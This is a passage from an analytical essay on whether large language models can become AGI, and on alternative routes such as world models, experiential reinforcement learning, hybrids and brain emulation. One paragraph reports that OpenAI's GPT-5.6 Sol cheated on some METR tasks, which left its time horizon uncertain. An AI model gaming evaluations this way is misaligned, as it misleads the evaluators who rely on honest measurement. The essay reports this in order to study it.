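Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks answers part of this objection. A model that tries to prove a theorem has a goal, and the proof checker Lean shows whether it has succeeded. But this learning happens at the company that develops the model, on tasks that its engineers chose, and it stops when they release the model. After that, an agent can read its earlier notes or a long record of the conversation, but its parameters don't change as it works.

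Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next, who has never touched the instrument. No notes would be good enough. Continuing to train the model on each new experience doesn't work well either, because neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, a problem researchers have known about since the 1980s. *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories, although the model did well in several other areas.

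Companies can work around this because they release new models every few months and can train them on what earlier ones got wrong. Every copy then benefits at once, which no human workforce can match. Amodei suggested in early 2026 that developers might solve learning on the job within a year or two, or find that they don't need it. Still, nearly every working adult can pick up an unfamiliar job over several months. A system that can't do this doesn't match human ability across virtually all cognitive tasks, even if it can prove theorems that no person could. Sutton's objection therefore holds for the systems now on sale, though his prediction that another kind of system will overtake them has no date and remains untested.

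### Reliability over many steps

LeCun has also argued that LLMs must become unreliable as their answers get longer. If each token has an independent chance e of taking the answer off course, the chance that n tokens all stay on course is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1 percent, the chance of staying on course is 37 percent after 100 tokens and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000.

The calculation is right, but it assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. Reasoning models often detect an error and backtrack, and agents run tests. If a model catches and repairs 99 percent of its errors, the effective error rate falls from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, and the chance of producing 1,000 tokens without an unrepaired error rises to 90 percent. Agents that work for hours produce far more than 1,000 tokens, so the strong form of LeCun's argument has failed.

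In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that METR's early results roughly fit a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time. If so, a system that completes tasks that take a person 40 hours half the time would complete 13-hour tasks 80 percent of the time, but would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of about 35 minutes. For many jobs, 99 percent reliability matters more than 50 percent reliability on longer tasks. METR doesn't measure the task length at which systems are 99 percent reliable, because that would require many more very short tasks and one broken task could distort the result.

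Gary Marcus has made unreliability his central objection for years. He argues that neural networks do well on problems close to their training data and fail unpredictably elsewhere. In March 2022 he published an essay titled *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and in the following years AI improved faster than almost anyone had forecast. Two months after the essay, he offered Elon Musk a bet on five things that he thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029:

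- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Marcus looks likely to be wrong about proofs, given how much mathematics AI has translated into Lean this year. His prediction about cooking is much safer. His predictions about novels and code depend on the word "reliably", and OpenAI's internal success rates suggest that he was right to include it.

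Some models fail in ways that few people expected in 2022. In June, METR couldn't give a firm time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some of the tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR ignores those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. Greater ability doesn't fix this kind of unreliability and may make it worse.

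Marcus also counts some of the recent successes as evidence for his view. He has long favored combining neural networks with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules, and he argued in 2025 that models that write and run code do this. A language model that uses Lean does too. This is a fair point about which designs work, but in making it he concedes that a system built around an LLM can do things he doubted LLMs could do alone.

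### Problems unlike any in the training data

François Chollet, a former Google engineer, measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, not by the skills it already has. In 2019 he published a set of puzzles to test this. Each shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. People find most of them easy. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o, a much larger project, scored only 5 percent in 2024.

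In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent on the puzzles, and 88 percent with far more computing power. Chollet accepted that this was a real advance and that o3 could adapt to problems it hadn't seen before. He had been right that bigger pretrained models would not master the puzzles, since that took reasoning during the test. But o3 was built on an LLM, so people were wrong to conclude from the earlier low scores that no such system could solve them.

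His third version, ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games that have no instructions. People could solve all of them, while the best AI models scored below 1 percent. Scores have since risen. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 improved after changes to two settings let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. Some of the early failure was therefore due to how testers had connected the model to the games. Each of Chollet's tests has at first exposed a real weakness, which developers have then reduced or removed faster than most people expected. It is unclear whether he and others will run out of new tests.

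### Data, power and chips

The scaling formula also shows why a shortage of resources could stop LLMs short of AGI. If every hundredfold increase in computing only halves the avoidable loss, costs soon become prohibitive. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people have published the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, and that developers would run out of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

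Reinforcement learning makes this limit less serious, because a model generates its own attempts and needs only new problems and a way to check the answers. Problems with checkable answers are plentiful in mathematics and programming but far scarcer in law or management. The data shortage may therefore widen the chasm that Kapoor and his co-authors describe, without stopping progress altogether.

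Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist who works on making AI models run more efficiently, argued from the limits of hardware in his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. He wrote that chips spend much of their energy moving data, that the easy improvements in chips are over, and that scaling had perhaps one or two years left before it became physically impractical. The two years end in December 2027, so his prediction could still come true, but there was no sign of a slowdown in 2026.

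METR's study of Anthropic estimated that progress there had roughly doubled in speed. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the study found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check these findings properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of speed from AI labor rules out the strongest claims that a lack of computing power would hold research back, but that such a shortage could still take effect later. That seems right. A shortage of chips or electricity would only delay AGI, unless the cost of each further step rises faster than people can find cheaper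 methods.

### Has AGI already arrived?

Some people think the debate about LLMs is over because LLMs are already AGI. Huang and Brockman announced this in September. The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen made a more careful argument in *Nature* in February 2026. They argue that people demand things of AGI that they don't demand of one another. No individual is expert in every field, free of errors or able to revolutionize physics, yet everyone agrees that people have general intelligence. They conclude that current LLMs have it too by that standard. They also point to a 2025 experiment in which judges who chatted with a person and with GPT-4.5 picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time.

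They are right that perfection is too much to ask, and their argument works against anyone who dismisses LLMs because of a few silly mistakes. It is less convincing about memory and learning. A person who couldn't retain anything from one day to the next would be intelligent but unable to hold most jobs. The 2025 experiment is also weak evidence, because the conversations lasted five minutes and passing for a person in a chat is much easier than doing a person's work.

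If AGI means matching human ability across virtually all cognitive tasks, it hasn't arrived. Agents at OpenAI still fail more than half of the two- to four-hour tasks that researchers give them, and models are worse than people at judging arguments. But current LLMs do meet some of the thresholds for AGI that people proposed in the past.

### What result would settle it?

Chollet has proposed that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer come up with tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Legg has similarly proposed having teams search for a machine's weak points for months. Both are good tests of AGI, but neither includes enough long, open-ended work to answer the critics of LLMs.

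A more direct test would be to give a system a hundred ordinary office jobs, for a year each, at firms it has no information about. The developers would not be allowed to retrain it by hand or build special tools for each job. Managers who didn't know which workers were machines would judge the results, including decisions that no computer could score. If the system did about as well as competent human employees in nearly all the jobs, that result would answer the objections raised by Sutton about learning, Marcus about reliability, Chollet about new problems, and Kapoor and his co-authors about open-ended work.

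A system that reached AGI would also have to be an LLM to show that LLMs can become AGI, and people should agree beforehand on what counts as an LLM. If developers reach AGI by adding a new kind of memory that learns continuously, LeCun and Sutton may credit the memory, while OpenAI and Anthropic may say that their language models became AGI. A reasonable rule is to count the system as an LLM if it still gets most of its knowledge from pretraining on text and reasons by producing tokens.

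No single failure could show that LLMs cannot become AGI, because the next model might succeed. The strongest evidence that they cannot would be several years in which developers greatly increased spending but the success rate on open-ended work barely improved, especially if a different kind of system then overtook LLMs with much less computing. So far, the success rate on OpenAI's delegated research tasks has doubled in seven months.

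## What other routes to AGI exist, and how much do they add?

If LLMs stall short of human ability, AGI will have to come from something else. The main alternatives are world models, agents that learn from their own experience, systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules, and computer copies of brains. Someone who thinks AGI is inevitable can reasonably argue that only one of these has to work, but the alternatives share some weaknesses, and most are already merging with LLMs.

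### Predicting the world without drawing it

The obvious way to build a world model is to train a network to generate the next frames of a video, but most of the detail in those frames doesn't matter. For a football match, the network has to predict how every blade of grass will move, while a player mainly needs to know where the ball is going. In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract summary of the scene and can leave out details like the movement of the grass.

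Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote at Meta, trained a model of this kind on more than a million hours of internet video. One network, the encoder, turns video into lists of numbers called representations. The researchers hid patches of each video, and a second network, the predictor, had to predict the representation of the hidden patches from the visible ones. Leaving out some details, the training error is

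|P(E(x)) − E′(y)|,

where x is the video with patches hidden, y is the whole video, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and E′ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The copy is there because the encoder could otherwise cheat. If it gave every video the same representation, every prediction would be perfect and the model would have learned nothing.

The researchers then trained another predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict how a scene changes when a robot arm moves. To use the arm, they give the system a picture of the goal. The system predicts the results of many sequences of movements and chooses the one predicted to end closest to the goal. The arm makes the first movement, and the system observes the scene again and makes a new plan.

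In two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data, a robot controlled by V-JEPA 2 picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 percent of trials, and did the same with a box in 65 percent. A system that had learned by imitating recorded robot movements succeeded in 15 percent of trials with the cup and 10 percent with the box. A third system, which planned by generating video, never completed the task and took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2.

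Putting a cup down is simple enough for a toddler, though. The researchers also did part of the robot's planning by giving it intermediate pictures, one with the object in its grip and one with the object near its destination. They had to try several camera positions before they found one that worked.

Planning further ahead is the main obstacle. Small errors accumulate with each imagined step, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. With ten options at every step, there are a thousand plans of three steps and a billion billion plans of eighteen. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) reduced the problem by training one small network both to predict and to suggest promising actions. Across ten simulated tasks, it reached the goal 93.5 percent of the time, compared with 50.9 percent for an earlier JEPA. But on four of the tasks, with goals 100 steps away, it succeeded only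 46.2 percent of the time, compared with 10.9 percent for the earlier model. Progress on these longer tasks is fast, but from a low level.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion to pursue this approach, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In October he and Randall Balestriero reported that a small model with good training data formed a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times larger (Cadot, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, 2026). This is some evidence that LLMs learn about the world inefficiently. But AGI would also have to argue legal cases and prove theorems, and the published results for JEPAs are mostly about seeing and moving.

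Developers can combine world models with LLMs, even though the two learn from different data and predict different things. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model, and the combined system answered questions about videos better than other systems of its size. The researchers also want to give robots their goals in words instead of pictures, which would require a language model. If world models are essential to AGI, they may be part of a system that people still call an LLM.

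### Learning from experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that a system that mainly imitates people can't go far beyond them. Its main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians. AlphaProof then produced a hundred million more by attempting proofs and having a proof-checker test them, and it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

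Silver and Sutton want agents to learn in this way from the whole world, over months or years, with what they call grounded rewards, which are based on the actual results of an agent's actions. An expert who reads a cake recipe can only guess how the cake will taste, and an agent that learns from the expert's guesses will never discover a good recipe that the expert underrates. A grounded reward could come from someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was good. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and the agent would use the user's feedback on how satisfied they were to correct the formula if it started to reward the wrong thing.

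Reinforcement learning has done best in games and mathematics, where an agent can make millions of attempts quickly. Elsewhere, gathering experience is slower. Suppose a health agent needed a hundred million trials, as many as AlphaProof had proofs, and each piece of advice took three months to show results. Even with a million users at once, the trials would take 25 years. The agent would have to learn from far fewer trials, as people do, or learn a world model and use it to plan. Silver and Sutton suggest the second option, so their approach partly depends on LeCun's.

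Such an agent would also have to keep learning without forgetting what it already knew. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls such forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. This algorithm repeatedly resets a few little-used units in a network so that the network can keep learning. In a 2024 *Nature* article, Sutton and his colleagues showed that it works against a related problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new. Keeping old skills is a separate problem, and the cure has yet to be shown at the scale of a modern LLM.

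Sutton and Silver have both started companies. Sutton left the programmer John Carmack's company this summer to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, the power a brain uses (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. It raised $1.1 billion in April in Europe's largest-ever seed round, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*.

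LLM developers have already adopted much of this approach. AlphaProof included a pretrained language model, and Silver and Sutton cite DeepSeek's reinforcement learning as a sign that the change had begun. The remaining part is learning that continues throughout an agent's working life. If LLM developers manage that too, the two routes will differ mainly in how much the system learned from people at the start.

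### Adding explicit rules

A symbolic program, such as a tax calculator, applies its rules reliably, but somebody has to supply those rules, and there may be too many possible steps to search through. Neural networks are good at guessing which steps look promising, so a hybrid uses a network to suggest steps and a symbolic program to work out or check the consequences.

DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, from 2024, is a clear example of a hybrid. Its symbolic half derives everything that follows from a diagram by the rules of geometry. If that doesn't prove the theorem, a language model adds something to the diagram, such as the midpoint of a side, and the symbolic half runs again. The program solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems. The best hybrid results so far are probably this year's computer-checked proofs, if an LLM that works with Lean counts as a hybrid.

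In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger tested how well rules work without a neural network. Their program, AlexNot, searches for short programs that explain the examples in ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's colored-grid puzzles. It solved 13.33 percent of a public set, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the neural network that had won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53 percent on the contest's leaderboard. LLMs had passed 50 percent on these puzzles by early 2026, but at a vastly higher cost, so AlexNot is better evidence that rules can make reasoning cheap than that they can replace neural networks. Case and Danger don't recommend returning to purely symbolic AI.

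The main obstacle for hybrids is that most work has no complete set of rules. A program can check that the dates in a contract are consistent, but it has no rule for whether the client should sign. Hybrids therefore do best on the tasks that LLMs already do best, and don't obviously help with open-ended ones.

LLM developers have absorbed the hybrid route more fully than any other, since agents that write and run code are already hybrids, as Marcus pointed out. Hybrids are also merging with world models. For example, *Vision-Predictor-Action*, a 2026 paper on robots, combines JEPA predictors with symbolic methods. Counting hybrids as a separate chance of reaching AGI would mostly count LLMs twice.

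### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation, which Chalmers used to argue that AGI is possible, is also an engineering program. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that reproduces a brain's outputs through the same internal causes. An LLM trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary didn't mention, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory, or report that it was missing.

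Researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living animal. After the animal dies, they slice its brain into sections tens of nanometers thick, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace every neuron from slice to slice. This produces a wiring diagram called a connectome. Finally, they build a computer model from the diagram and adjust it until its activity matches the recordings.

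At the time of the report, the adult fruit fly's brain was the largest with a complete connectome. It has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Zanichelli and colleagues note that models based on it have predicted how the fly's circuits control feeding and grooming. The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers had mapped densely was one cubic millimeter, out of more than 400. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's.

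The cost of mapping brains is falling quickly. Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 for the first connectome, that of the worm *C. elegans*, and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping the neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the total below $100 billion. This projection may be optimistic for human brains, because mammals' neurons are larger and more complicated, and people still have to correct the tracing.

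Computing power is less of a problem. A human-scale simulation would need about 10¹⁹ operations per second, which the largest AI data centers can probably already supply, though memory and the connections between chips are harder to provide. The *CerebroSim* project (2026) has built a simulator for 100 trillion neural connections, roughly the scale of a human brain. But without a human connectome, a simulation of that size isn't a copy of anyone's brain.

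Even a connectome wouldn't be enough to simulate a brain. It shows which neurons are connected but usually not how strongly they affect each other or which chemicals they use. Scientists have had the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, since 1986, and their models still reproduce only basic behaviors. A neuroscientist quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute also concludes that the diagram alone is insufficient. He wants to add the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. Nobody has yet recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at once, even the worm's.

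Forecasts reflect these difficulties. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says human brain emulation is a matter of "when, not if", but probably a few decades away. According to Sarma and colleagues, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that there was about a 50 percent chance of achieving it by 2064. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) considers a coarse model of the mouse brain feasible within five years, but it would leave out much of what an emulation has to copy. Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, so more money and staff might speed it up considerably.

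Emulation differs from LLMs far more than the other routes do. It could work even if nobody understood intelligence well enough to design it. But it also relies on AI, because neural networks do most of the tracing that made connectomes affordable. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), which simulated a fly's brain and nerve cord, used Claude to write some of its code. If AI keeps improving, emulation will get easier, but AGI will probably arrive by another route first.

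### Could LLMs find their own successor?

LLMs might lead to AGI without becoming AGI themselves, if LLM agents that do AI research discover a better design. The idea of machines that improve how machines learn is old. Schmidhuber (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, traces it to his student thesis. In 2025 Silver described a DeepMind system that had found its own reinforcement learning algorithm, which outperformed human-designed ones (*DeepMind built an AI that invents*).

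A new learning algorithm is fairly easy to test by training a small network with it and measuring the result. Agents could try thousands of variations without good judgment about any of them. But some ideas prove useful only when tested at large scale. Neural networks looked mediocre for decades until researchers had enough data and computing power to train large ones. An agent that kept only what worked in small experiments might have discarded them. Agents' weak research judgment would matter most in such cases.

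So it is quite plausible that LLMs will find improvements to existing methods, but less clear that they will find a replacement for themselves. But human researchers with a promising idea, including those who think LLMs are a dead end, can already test it much faster by using agents to write the code. This makes the other routes more likely to succeed, but it also makes them depend on how good LLMs become.

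### Does one of them have to work?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that LLMs have a 50 percent chance of producing AGI by 2100, a new kind of learning system has a 30 percent chance, and brain emulation has a 20 percent chance. If the routes are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8, or 28 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 72 percent. With ten independent routes at 20 percent each, it would be 89 percent. The many-routes argument is appealing because many routes that are each unlikely to succeed can together make AGI nearly certain.

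But now suppose there is a 20 percent risk of a single obstacle that blocks all three routes. If each route's overall chance stays the same, its chance when the obstacle is absent must be higher, at 62.5, 37.5 and 25 percent. The chance that at least one succeeds is then

0.8 × (1 − 0.375 × 0.625 × 0.75) ≈ 0.66.

The total has fallen from 72 to 66 percent, and adding more routes can't raise it above 80 percent if the same obstacle would block them too. Ten routes with a 20 percent chance each would now give a total of 75 percent instead of 89.

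A shared obstacle also changes what people should conclude if LLMs fail.

| | Independent routes | 20% risk of a shared obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the three works | 72% | 66% |
| One of the other two works, if the first has failed | 44% | 32% |

In the second case, the failure of LLMs would be evidence that the obstacle exists. LLMs have a 50 percent chance of failing, and the obstacle accounts for 20 of those 50 percentage points, so their failure would raise the obstacle's probability from 20 to 40 percent.

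The cost of computing is one obstacle that different routes to AGI plausibly share. Silver's company has rejected the LLM companies' methods but still rents Nvidia chips through Google Cloud (Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). A rise in chip prices, or a crash that scared off investors, would hurt nearly everyone trying to build AGI. Sutton's 20-watt machine would avoid this problem, if it could be built.

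Another shared obstacle is a missing idea. LLM agents struggle with long, open-ended projects and world models struggle with long plans, while Silver and Sutton's agents would have to pursue goals for years. These may be three versions of one unsolved problem. Brain emulation could avoid it, because someone who copies a brain doesn't need to know how it plans. If the shared obstacle blocked only the first two routes in the example, the total would be 69 percent instead of 66. So an unlikely route adds more if it fails for different reasons than the others. A hybrid that is mostly an LLM adds very little, because it would fail for mostly the same reasons as an LLM.

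A ban could block every route to AGI if governments worded it broadly enough. A law against human-level machines would cover brain emulation, for example, but a law against very large training runs would not. A war that destroyed the chip factories would also affect every route.

These obstacles matter more for whether AGI arrives by a given date than for whether it ever arrives, since computing may get cheaper after 2100 and someone may find the missing idea. Only permanent obstacles, such as human extinction or a ban that never lapses, limit the total probability that AGI will come eventually. Whether such an obstacle will occur is a question about premise 4 of the argument from progress, and adding more routes does little to answer it.

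The alternatives support premise 2, that people can reach AGI by continuing to improve their machines. If LLMs proved to be a dead end, AGI would probably take longer, perhaps decades longer, because the other routes are less developed and have attracted far less money. But the failure of one method wouldn't show that AGI will never come. Researchers have abandoned methods before, including expert systems, and AI continued to improve.

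If LLMs become AGI, nobody will need the general argument from progress to show that AGI will arrive. The argument matters mainly if LLMs fail, and its defenders would then have to explain why the next method should succeed when the most expensive one had not.
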